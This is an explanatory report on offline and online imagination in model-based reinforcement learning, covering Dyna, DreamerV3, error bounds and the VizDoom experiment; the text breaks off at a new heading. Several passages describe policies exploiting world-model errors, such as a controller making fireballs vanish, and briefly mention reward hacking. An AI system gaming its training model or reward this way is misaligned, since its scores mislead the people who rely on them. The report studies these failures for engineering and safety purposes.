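# Offline and online imagination in model-based reinforcement learning: evidence, error correction and safety

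## What imagination is and the two ways of using it

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error and also learns a model of how its surroundings respond. The agent can then practise on experience that the model generates, which researchers call imagination. This practice takes computing time but avoids the hours, wear and occasional accidents of real trials. However, the model is an approximation, and an agent that practises on wrong predictions learns the wrong behaviour.

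In *offline imagination*, the model is learned from a fixed set of recordings, and no new real data arrive while the agent learns. In *online imagination*, the agent alternates between practising in the model and running real trials, and the model is repeatedly retrained on the results. The difference matters mostly because real trials can expose the model's errors while the agent is still learning, when many would otherwise be found only after release.

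### The basic terms

Take a small wheeled robot that has to reach its charger on the far side of a room. Its *state* is whatever bears on what happens next: position, heading, battery level. Its *actions* are to drive forward, turn or stop. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has chosen, say 1 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

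R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a route that reaches the charger on the tenth step returns 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and a twenty-step detour returns about 0.14, so maximizing the return favors the shorter route. The *value* of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state.

A *world model* predicts the next state or observation, and usually the reward, from the current state and an action. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives this as the narrow definition in reinforcement learning and notes that much recent work stretches the term to general-purpose simulators. This report uses the narrow sense. The robot can produce an *imagined rollout*, such as a predicted drive across the room, by feeding each predicted state back into the model as the next starting point. Errors accumulate over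 the rollout. If every prediction adds an error of five centimetres in the same direction, a twenty-step rollout ends a metre from where the robot would be.

### The Dyna loop

Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, introduced an early and still standard way of combining real and imagined experience in 1990, under the name Dyna. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, wrote out the inner loop in eight lines, which come down to this:

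1. Act. In state x the policy picks action a, and the agent observes the next state y and the reward r.
2. Record the result and update the world model, so that it predicts y and r for action a in state x.
3. Learn from the real step. Move the value estimate e(x) towards r + γe(y). If r + γe(y) came out above the old estimate, make action a more likely in x; if below, less likely.
4. Practise. Pick a state, let the policy pick an action, take y and r from the model, and apply the updates of step 3 again. Do this k times.
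5. Go back to step 1.

The same learning rule applies to real and imagined steps. This keeps the scheme simple, but it also means that a false prediction changes the policy just as a real observation would.

Sutton tested the loop in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. He compared k = 0 (no imagination) with 10 and 100 imagined steps per real step, averaging over 100 runs. With k = 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without imagination, each trip added only one more step to the policy, counting back from the goal, whereas the agent with imagination used the model to pass the goal's value back to earlier squares and had a policy reaching almost to the start by the end of the second trip.

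His other two experiments changed the maze partway through, which made a correct model wrong. In the first, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna built on Q-learning, which stores a value for every pair of state and action, found the new route after about 800 steps. The original version, which has a separate policy, earned almost no further reward. Its model received new data just as the others' did, so updating a model with real experience does not guarantee recovery.

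For the second change, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact, which made the change harder to notice. Only the version with an exploration bonus found the shortcut. The bonus added ε√n to the reward for any action that the agent had not tried for n steps, where ε is a small constant. The other two versions kept to the long route, so they never collected the observation that would have corrected their models. Before the change, the bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward because the agent kept using steps to re-check what it already had right.

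*Self-correction*, the repair of model errors by real data that the current policy produces, works better when the model is too optimistic than when it is too pessimistic. If the model wrongly predicts a good route, the policy takes it and the real outcome corrects the prediction. But the policy avoids a route where the model wrongly predicts a wall, so that error can last indefinitely.

### The same loop in DreamerV3

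Sutton's model was a table with an entry for each square and action. A robot with a camera needs a model that can generalise, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks instead of tables. In its system, DreamerV3, an encoder compresses each image into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary of past codes and actions. From that summary the model predicts the next code without seeing the next image, so it can run forward without camera input. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.

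Two more networks do the learning that step 3 did in Dyna. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates value. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment by sampling from the actor, and stores what happens in a replay buffer.
2. The world model trains on sequences from the buffer.
3. Starting from states in those sequences, the actor and the world model together generate imagined rollouts of 16 steps.
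4. The critic learns to predict the returns of these rollouts, and the actor shifts towards actions whose return beat the critic's estimate. A small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring.

All of this happens while the agent collects more data. The actor learns only from imagined rollouts. The critic also trains on replayed real sequences, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for the imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues added the training on real sequences for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

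A 16-step rollout is short for a discount factor of 0.997. If rewards arrive evenly, about 95% of the discounted return comes after the rollout ends (0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.95), and the critic has to estimate it. Short rollouts limit how far the model's errors can accumulate, but they make much of the return estimate depend on the critic, which is also a learned network.

DreamerV3 is best known for learning to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained there managed it within 100 million environment steps, or roughly 58 days of continuous play at the game's rate of 36,000 steps per half hour. An agent can die any number of times in the game during training, but few owners of a physical robot would accept unlimited failures.

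### Taking away the return path

In both loops, real actions feed back into the model. Offline imagination removes this feedback. Dyna's steps 1 and 2 happen once, before learning starts, or someone else's recordings replace them, and DreamerV3's replay buffer stops growing. The rest of each system can stay the same, and it can still achieve a lot. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presented DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds in Minecraft using only offline data.

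An offline agent cannot extend its *coverage*, meaning how far the training data include the states and actions that a policy reaches. Suppose an operator recorded the charger robot's drives and always steered around a thick rug. The model has no data on the rug and may predict that the robot crosses it like bare floor. While practising in the model, the policy learns a shortcut across the rug. An online learner would have to get stuck on the real rug to discover the error, but the failure would be in its training data by the next update. An offline learner would go on practising the shortcut until release.

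Many real arrangements fall between these two. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described repeated rounds of collecting data with the current controller, training the model on that data, and training the controller inside the model, until the task is solved. A single round is offline imagination, and the procedure turns into Dyna as the rounds get shorter and more numerous. They also proposed rewarding the controller in the real environment for reaching places where the model predicts badly, which is similar to Sutton's bonus. Companies that operate robots can work in similar, slow rounds. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe a process that uses recorded experience for training and requires the resulting candidate model to be validated before release.

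Another intermediate case is offline training followed by online fine-tuning, where the agent starts from recordings and continues with real trials. It matters whether the new data also update the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber mention earlier work that trained a policy with a model's help and then fine-tuned only the policy in the real environment. An agent trained this way improves with practice, but its world model's errors remain and carry over into any later imagination.

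The number of rounds is therefore not enough to place a system on the scale. Another thousand hours of the operator's careful driving would add data but no crossings of the rug. Self-correction requires collecting data with the current policy and retraining the model on them. Robot systems that retrain their model on their own trials meet both conditions.

### Two meanings of "online"

Engineers also use "online" to describe computation that happens while a machine is running. A robot that uses its model to choose each next action is doing *decision-time planning*, often called online planning. This is separate from the difference between online and offline imagination, which depends on whether new real data reach the learner.

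An agent can learn online without planning online, and vice versa. DreamerV3 learns online but takes its actions directly from the actor, with no lookahead. A robot with a frozen model can replan at every step without learning anything. Gao and colleagues note that new observations during execution can change the estimate of the physical state, and therefore the next action, without changing the model's parameters.

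On a wet floor, the charger robot moves only 7 centimetres per command, but its frozen model, trained on dry floor, predicts 10. The charger is 70 centimetres away, so the robot plans seven commands. After the first, the camera shows that it has moved only 7 centimetres, and it plans again from there. Replanning with this feedback gets it to the charger after ten commands, but it doesn't correct the model, which will still predict 10 centimetres per command on later trips.

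This kind of replanning handles errors that the next action can correct. It helps much less when a single wrong prediction can cause a failure that later actions can't correct. If the same robot brakes at the top of a staircase and slides further than the model predicted, the corrected state estimate comes too late to prevent a fall.

### Model exploitation: the VizDoom experiment

A policy shows *model exploitation* when it scores well in the world model because of the model's errors, but badly in reality. Ha and Schmidhuber gave the classic demonstration in 2018, in a scenario of VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved when the average over 100 games is above 750.

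Ha and Schmidhuber trained their agent offline. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary search to find the parameters that let it survive longest there.

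In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, a trick that doesn't exist in the real game. The controller also had an unusual advantage because it received the recurrent network's hidden state as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player the game engine's internal memory instead of the screen.

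The remedy was noise. The recurrent network outputs a mixture of probability distributions, so that "the monster fires" and "the monster waits" can be separate outcomes, and the model draws one of them at each step. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls the draw. At low temperature the model almost always produces the likeliest outcome; at high temperature unlikely ones turn up more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game (mean score ± spread):

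| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the model and beat 820, then the best score on the public leaderboard. The spread of 556 indicates that many individual games still ended early. At 1.30, the imagined game became so erratic that the controller learned to play more cautiously, and its scores were lower on average and varied far less.

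Noise seems to have helped in two ways. It made tricks that depend on one exact response from the model harder for the search to find, because they stop working once the responses vary. It also prevented the failure at τ = 0.10, where the model had settled into the outcome in which monsters do not fire, whatever the controller did. The controller then had nothing to dodge and nothing to learn. It was hardly exploiting a trick, but its score was just as false.

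Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best temperature, since scores in the model were highest at 0.10. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the whole agent had about six million parameters, while DreamerV3 agents have 12 to 400 million. Its figures can't be used to estimate how often current models fail like this.

Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment complicates the idea that model errors come simply from gaps in the data. Random players survived about 210 steps out of a possible 2,100, so nearly all of the 10,000 recorded games must have ended in the player's death. The recordings contained many fireballs, yet at low temperature the model produced none. Ha and Schmidhuber stopped after one round of data collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether training the model on the failed controllers' own games would have corrected it.

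## What theory proves about model errors with and without new data

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions. Action A gives a reward of 5, and the agent has enough data on it that its model also predicts 5. Action B gives −100, but the model predicts 10. Action C gives 10, but the model predicts 2. B and C are both rare in the data. Each action's reward is fixed, so one real trial is enough to correct the prediction for that action.

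An offline learner trains in the model, finds that B gives the highest reward there, and adopts B as its policy. After release it loses 100 at every step, because its experience never updates the model.

An offline learner with an *uncertainty penalty*, a deduction from imagined reward where the model is unreliable, does much better. If the penalty is 6 for rare actions, B counts as 4 and C as −4, so the learner picks A and earns 5 per step. The penalty only has to exceed B's predicted lead of 5 over A, not match B's true error of 110, so a penalty of 4 would be too small. But C gets the same deduction as B, and the learner never finds out that C was the best of the three.

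A greedy online learner, which always takes the action with the highest prediction, starts with B and loses 100. The model's prediction for B drops to −100, so the learner takes A from then on and never tries C, which has a prediction of 2.

The online learner can also use Sutton's exploration bonus, which here adds √n to the score of an action it has not tried for n steps. With the bonus, it also starts with B and loses 100. It then takes A until C has gone untried for ten steps, when C's score of 2 + √10 exceeds A's score of 5. The learner tries C, finds that its reward is 10, and stays with it except to check A every 27 steps.

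| Learner | Errors corrected | Total reward over 1,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | none | −100,000 |
| Offline with uncertainty penalty | none | 5,000 |
| Online, greedy | B | 4,895 |
| Online with exploration bonus | B and C | 9,665 |

As in Sutton's mazes, real trials corrected the overestimate but not the underestimate, until the bonus led the agent to try C. However, both online learners discovered B's error only by taking B and incurring the loss, and that one loss leaves the greedy online learner 105 behind the cautious offline one. The totals also assume that the agent survives. If B sends a robot down a staircase, the robot may never get to use the corrected model. The bonus also grows no matter how bad B turned out to be. After about 12,100 steps, it outweighs the known loss and the agent takes B again.

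### Recordings of someone who knew more

The penalty works in this example because B is rare in the data. But a model can also make a false prediction from thousands of recordings if the recorded actor chose its actions using information the model never receives.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The agent that produced the data could see the bear, so it mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. The model predicts the reward from the actions alone.

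Suppose the agent hugged 95% of the teddies and 5% of the grizzlies. Then 95% of the recorded hugs went to teddies, so the model predicts an average reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925 for entering the forest and hugging. The true average for hugging every bear is 0.25. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner using this model will send it into the forest, where even the best policy averages only 0.5.

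More recordings of the same kind only strengthen the model's estimate of 0.925. The planner needs the effect of an *intervention*, which here is the reward from a hug given regardless of the bear. The recordings show only an association between hugs and rewards, and Rezende and colleagues explain that, in general, neither more such data nor a larger network can turn that association into the effect of an intervention. A model that also predicts what the agent will see in the forest avoids the error, but many systems, including DeepMind's planning system MuZero, leave out part of the observation to save computation.

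The false prediction of 10 for B could have the same cause. If a human operator took B only when it was safe, the data on B would be plentiful and show only good outcomes, so a penalty for scarce data would not change the prediction.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces a related problem to a choice between two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games then plays without this information and picks a box at random. Because the opened box always held the prize in the training data, the model predicts with certainty that its chosen box does too, when the true probability is ½.

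The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention. The agent's choice carries no information about where the prize is, so the two arrangements of the boxes keep probability ½ each, and averaging over them gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. This requires knowing that the expert's choice depended on the prize's location, which a dataset of opened boxes and their contents doesn't show.

Ortega and colleagues distinguish their problem, which they call self-delusion, from confounding in the data. Their model describes the expert's games correctly, and the error comes from treating the model's own action as if the expert had chosen it. The forest model, in contrast, learned the wrong quantity. With either model, an agent that practises on the predictions gets more reward from an action in imagination than in reality. Ortega and colleagues also note that in many domains the observations are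 rich enough to reveal what the expert knew, and predictions are then the same whether an action is treated as the agent's own or the expert's.

Whether new data help depends on who collects them. An agent that opens boxes without inside information finds a frog half the time, and training on those results corrects the model. In the forest, the agent's own data can stay misleading, even with online learning, because the policy acts on an observation of the bear that the model still does not receive. Rezende and colleagues address this by giving the model a variable from inside the policy that lies between the policy's observation and its action. Engineers can do this with their own agent, because they control its workings, but hardly with a human operator in old recordings.

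### How a small error per step adds up

Even with clean data, a model is usually slightly wrong. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, bounds how far this error can distort the estimated value of a policy. It uses *total variation* as the measure of prediction error, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a robot slips on 10% of its turns and the model predicts 11%, the total variation is 0.01.

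Let e be the largest such error over all states and actions. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and suppose that the model predicts them correctly. Then for every policy:

|value in the model − real value| ≤ γeR_max / (1 − γ)²

The square comes from two effects. In one step, the model misplaces at most a share e of the probability, and this can make the agent lose at most its entire remaining return, R_max/(1 − γ). The same error can happen at every later step, and summing the discounted steps gives a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

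With R_max = 1 and e = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of a possible 100, so a model that is 99% right at every step has almost no guarantee. Errors in predicted reward are milder because they don't lead the agent into the wrong states. A reward prediction that is off by 0.01 everywhere changes the value by at most 1 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

The figure of 99 turns out to be too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share e of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They track instead how much the real and the predicted distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e)ᵗ, so with e = 0.01 it takes 69 steps to fall to half. For correct rewards between 0 and 1, their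 limit is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

which gives 0.83 instead of 0.9 at γ = 0.9, and 49.7 instead of 99 at γ = 0.99.

No proof can lower these numbers without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches them. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1. In the model, it leaves that state with probability e at each step and receives no reward afterwards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such tightness results that progress requires changing what the model learns to predict well, because a sharper analysis of the same errors won't provide it.

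The lemma applies to a fixed policy. An agent that searches the model for the best policy can lose twice as much, because the model may overestimate the value of the policy the agent chooses and underestimate the value of the best one. At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the loss can reach 99.5 out of a possible 100.

Offline and online imagination differ mainly in where the error e is small. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a small worst-case error over all states and actions is hard to achieve or even to assess. Training reduces the average error on the available data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma, with a constant twice as large, that needs only the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. That average can be very different from the training error. The charger robot's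 model might have an average error of 0.001 on the operator's recordings, but a policy that cuts across the unrecorded rug spends its time in states that the training error doesn't cover, where the model's error may be close to 1.

### Short rollouts from real states

If errors build up with every imagined step, an obvious response is to imagine fewer steps. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) tried to derive the right number from theory. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), is a form of online imagination. The agent acts, retrains its model on all real data so far, and generates many short rollouts, each starting from a randomly chosen real state.

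They first considered full-length rollouts. Their theorem states that real return ≥ return in the model − C, so any improvement in the model that exceeds C is also an improvement in reality. C contains the same squared factor as the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and a model error of 0.01, C is 198 even if the policy has not changed since it collected the data. The highest possible return is 100, so no policy can improve by more than C.

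For rollouts of k steps that branch off from real states, C depends on the model error m on the data of the previous policy, and on p, the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since then (again in total variation):

C = 2R_max × [ γᵏ⁺¹p/(1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)p/(1 − γ) + k(m + 2p)/(1 − γ) ]

Longer rollouts shrink the terms with γᵏ because more of the experience comes from the new policy, but they increase the last term because more of the experience also comes from the model. One extra step reduces the γᵏ terms by a total of γᵏp/(1 − γ) and increases the last term by (m + 2p)/(1 − γ), which is always at least twice as much. The best k is therefore 0, which means not using the model at all, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge.

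The cause is the term 2p, which assumes the worst case for how much the model's error grows when the policy changes. To measure the actual growth, Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from a single policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error grew as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They then replaced m + 2p with m′, the model's error under the new policy. With this change, an extra imagined step is worth taking as long as m′ is smaller than γᵏp. At γ = 0.99, with p = 0.05 and m′ = 0.04, the best length is 23 steps. If m′ is larger than p, the best length is 0 again.

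This argument motivates short rollouts but doesn't quite prove that MBPO works. Janner and colleagues concede that m′ is hard to control, because training only keeps the error low on the old policy's data. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) also found a mismatch between the theorem for branched rollouts and the algorithm. The proof treats each later state as the product of a single branch from the real data, but in the implementation several overlapping branches contribute to it.

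The experiments are more convincing. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, which uses the same learning rule without a model, did after 3 million. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were useless. Janner and colleagues saw no model exploitation on the hopper. Across their tasks, returns tended to be lower in the model than in the real environment.

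Rollout length explains only part of this. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) observes that the stored real data determine both where the model is accurate and which states rollouts start from. In MBPO, both change with the current policy because the agent keeps adding its own trials. Offline, both stay tied to the recordings. Short rollouts still keep errors from accumulating, but they don't make any single prediction more accurate. If the recordings include the floor on both sides of the rug, a few imagined steps from its edge are enough to make the shortcut look good.

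### Which policies the data have to cover

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove and compare guarantees for learning with and without new data. "Agnostic" means that the guarantees hold even if no available model matches the real system exactly, which is usually the case for robots.

Each policy has a coverage number c, the largest factor by which it visits any state-action pair more often than that pair appears in the exploration data. If 0.01% of the recorded steps are on the rug and a policy spends 10% of its time there, its c is at least 1,000. If no recorded steps are on the rug, that policy's c is infinite.

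Their *batch* method is plain offline imagination. It fits a model to the exploration data, computes a good policy in that model, and stops. Ross and Bagnell count costs, so lower is better. For any comparison policy, such as the expert's or the best possible one:

cost of learned policy ≤ cost of comparison policy + planning error + ½(c_learned + c_comparison) × H × model error

H is γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of possible costs, much as in the simulation lemma. The model error is twice the total variation distance, averaged over the training data. The planning error is how much worse the computed policy performs in the model than the comparison policy does.

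The interactive method repeats the cycle many times. In each round, half of the new data come from the exploration source and half from running the current policy in the real system. The model then trains on everything collected so far. The guarantee becomes:

cost of best learned policy ≤ cost of comparison policy + planning error + c_comparison × H × model error

The learned policy can do worse than the comparison policy because of model errors in the places either policy visits. The interactive method collects half its training data by running the learned policy, so its training error already includes the model's errors in the places that policy visits, and the factor c_learned drops out. Its exploration data only has to cover the places the comparison policy visits. In the batch method, the exploration data has to cover the places both policies visit, although nobody knows in advance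 where the learned policy will go.

Let γ = 0.9 and let costs lie between 0 and 1, so that the total cost is at most 10 and H is 90. Take a model error of 0.001, c_learned = 1,000 for a policy that uses the rug, and c_comparison = 2 for the operator's own way of driving. The batch guarantee then allows the learned policy to be 45 worse than the operator, which rules nothing out because the total can't exceed 10. The interactive guarantee allows 0.18, leaving planning error aside. Using the same error for both slightly favors the interactive guarantee, since 0.001 is harder to achieve on data that include the robot's own attempts at crossing the rug.

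In practice, c_learned can also be large. Ross and Bagnell explain that a model with little data on some region may badly underestimate the cost there, and the search for a low-cost policy then leads to that region. They also show that the batch guarantee is tight, meaning that in some cases the loss is as large as the formula permits.

The interactive guarantee has conditions of its own:

- The exploration data must cover a good policy. The agent can't learn to match a policy that goes where nobody has looked, so a greedy online learner has no guarantee of ever finding action C.
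- Some model in the chosen class must predict all the collected data well.
- The learner must be *no-regret*: over many rounds, its average loss has to approach that of the best single model in hindsight.
- The planner must find nearly optimal policies in the model, and the cost function must be known.

If the model class is too poor for the agent to find a good policy, no model in the class will fit the accumulated data, so the engineers can see that they need a better class. With the batch method, the policy can be bad even when the training error is low.

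The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked from it at random. It doesn't limit how badly any single policy behaves in the real system, where the method has to run each policy to collect data.

Ross and Bagnell tested the interactive and batch methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. It had to hover despite random forces and, in one version, a control delay that the linear model could not represent. They used three sources of exploration data: small random deviations around the target, an expert controller, and the same expert with added noise. The interactive method learned to hover with all three and outperformed the expert. The batch method did well with only one source in each version of the task. An older method, which used the expert's data only in the first round and its own policies' data after that, improved at first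 and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to a lack of exploration. During training they cut off any flight that strayed too far from hovering, which can't be done with a real helicopter.

The batch method in Ross and Bagnell's comparison takes no precaution against uncertain predictions, so their result establishes the advantage of new data only over offline learning without such a safeguard. An uncertainty penalty is one such safeguard, meant to reduce c_learned by keeping the policy close to the data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) mentions strong guarantees for one offline method of this kind, MOReL, in which uncertain steps lead to a dead end in the model.

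### Policies in the wrong order

The bounds so far limit how far a predicted value can be from the real one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead defines exploitability by how a model ranks policies. A model is exploitable if one policy has a strictly higher value than another in the model but a strictly lower value in reality. This definition is *ordinal*, so the size of the difference doesn't matter. It is also broader than treating model exploitation as a failure of a particular agent, because no agent has to find the two policies.

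The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, any model that ranks the policies differently from reality is exploitable, provided that neither the model nor reality makes all policies equally good. The result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so restricting attention to either set doesn't rule out exploitation.

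The proof uses small changes to a policy. If one raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. To rule out such pairs, the model and reality must agree on the direction of improvement at every policy in the region. Because the value of a policy in a finite environment is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, agreement throughout a small region forces the same ranking everywhere.

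The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the model's ranking of policies already differs from the real one, and shows that at least one difference must be a reversal rather than a tie in only one of the rankings. A wrong model can still rank a whole family of policies correctly, as in one of the paper's examples, where the model's probabilities are off by as much as 0.14. The theorem also does not show that the reversals are large, since its proof finds them between policies that are almost identical.

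Engineers often choose among a few candidate controllers, so results for finite sets of policies would be useful. Joar Skalse and colleagues studied the related problem of reward hacking, where the model is right but the reward is wrong. They showed in 2022 that, under mild conditions, for every finite set of policies there is an imperfect reward that never reverses the policies' true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for world models and leaves open when one might hold.

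The missing guarantee is less serious than it sounds, because the paper's counterexample doesn't involve exploitation. It has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step whatever the model, another never earns it, and the third falls in between. Their ranking is therefore correct under every possible model, which disproves the general claim that a harmless but different ranking always exists. A finite set of policies may be safe or unsafe under a given model, and there is no known rule for determining which.

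To set aside trivial reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. For this weaker notion there is a positive result, the *safe horizon*. Let δ be the model's largest total-variation error over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

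H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

(This H is unrelated to the factor in Ross and Bagnell's bounds.) For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the root is √400 = 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11, or γ of about 0.909. For a horizon of 100 at the same tolerance, δ must be about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, partly because a tolerance of 1 is stricter when the possible return is 100 instead of 11. If the tolerance is a tenth of the possible return, the required δ is about 0.011 at a horizon of 11 and 0.0011 at a horizon of 100.

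The proof relies on Lobel and Parr's bound. If one policy is better than another by more than ε, but the model ranks it worse by more than ε, the model must misjudge the value of at least one of them by more than ε. The bound rules out errors that large below the safe horizon. The limit is tight in the worst case, but ordinary models can do much better. In two exploitable examples with γ = 0.9, the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest actual reversals were 0.7 and 4.4.

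The safe horizon limits how far ahead rewards count, so it doesn't guarantee that 11-step rollouts are safe. How far ahead rewards count depends on γ, so MBPO and DreamerV3 have long effective horizons despite their short rollouts.

### A model that keeps improving but is never perfect

Retraining on new data rarely produces a perfect model, and the theorem for large policy sets applies to every retrained version. Unless the model's ranking of policies is exactly right, some pair remains in the wrong order, so online imagination can't eliminate exploitability in this sense.

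New data can change which reversals remain. The three actions fit the definition if each one leads to a state that gives the stated reward. After its loss on B, the greedy online learner has a model that predicts a reward of 5 for A and 2 for C, but the true rewards are 5 for A and 10 for C. The model stays exploitable forever, but the agent misses only 5 reward per step. The dangerous reversal, which ranked B highest, disappeared after one trial because the policy chose B.

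With more actions, one trial may not be enough. After each correction, the agent searches the model again and finds the most attractive remaining overestimate. If fifty actions resemble B, the greedy learner tries all fifty and loses 5,000 before it settles on A.

The tolerance ε can also let a harmful model count as unexploitable. In the original model, B beats A by 5 and beats C by 8, while in reality B is worse than A by 105 and worse than C by 110. The definition calls a model exploitable only if the gap in the model and the gap in reality both exceed ε, so with ε = 8 this model counts as unexploitable even though it leads the agent to lose 100 at every step. The safe-horizon theorem gives a stronger guarantee. Where its condition holds, the two gaps add up to at most 2ε, so with ε = 1 a policy that scores higher in the model can be at most 2 worse in reality.

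That condition is hard for an online learner to meet. Real trials reduce errors where the policy goes, but δ is the largest error anywhere. A completely wrong prediction for one untried action keeps δ at 1, which limits the safe horizon to 1 + ε. A robot could drive the same route ten thousand times, predict it almost perfectly and still gain nothing from the theorem. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee does reflect better predictions along the route, because it averages the model's error over the places the policies visit and those in the exploration data. But it only ensures results as good as those of policies that the exploration data cover, so the robot would still need to leave its route sometimes.

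## Experiments that give offline and online learners the same data

Ross and Bagnell's guarantees favor a learner that runs its own policy. In an ordinary comparison of offline and online learning, however, the online learner both acts for itself and trains on different data, so it may perform better only because its data were better. A cleaner experiment trains both learners on the same data but lets only one of them choose the actions that produce those data.

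### The tandem design

The idea comes from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this design to learning agents. They called it *tandem* learning, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers. An active agent acts and learns as usual. A passive agent starts with different random weights and trains on the same batches of data in the same order, but its own actions never enter the data.

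These agents used Double DQN, which has no world model. It trains a network to estimate the return of each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from the same data that were good enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents gave their highest estimates to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but differed more for the alternatives, which were rare in the data.

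One likely cause of the passive agent's failure was *bootstrapping*, in which an agent uses its own estimate of the next state's value as part of its training target, so one error can lead to another. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets instead. The passive agent stopped overestimating values relative to the active agent, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger but was not their main cause. When the active agent took more random actions, the relative gap between the two agents narrowed. Storing more past data mostly slowed the passive agent's decline.

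A harsher test used a trained agent and a copy of it. The original was frozen, and the copy was trained on the games the original went on to play. The copy started out equally good but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. The original seldom tried inferior actions, so the data did little to correct errors in the copy's estimates for those actions.

### Three DreamerV3 agents

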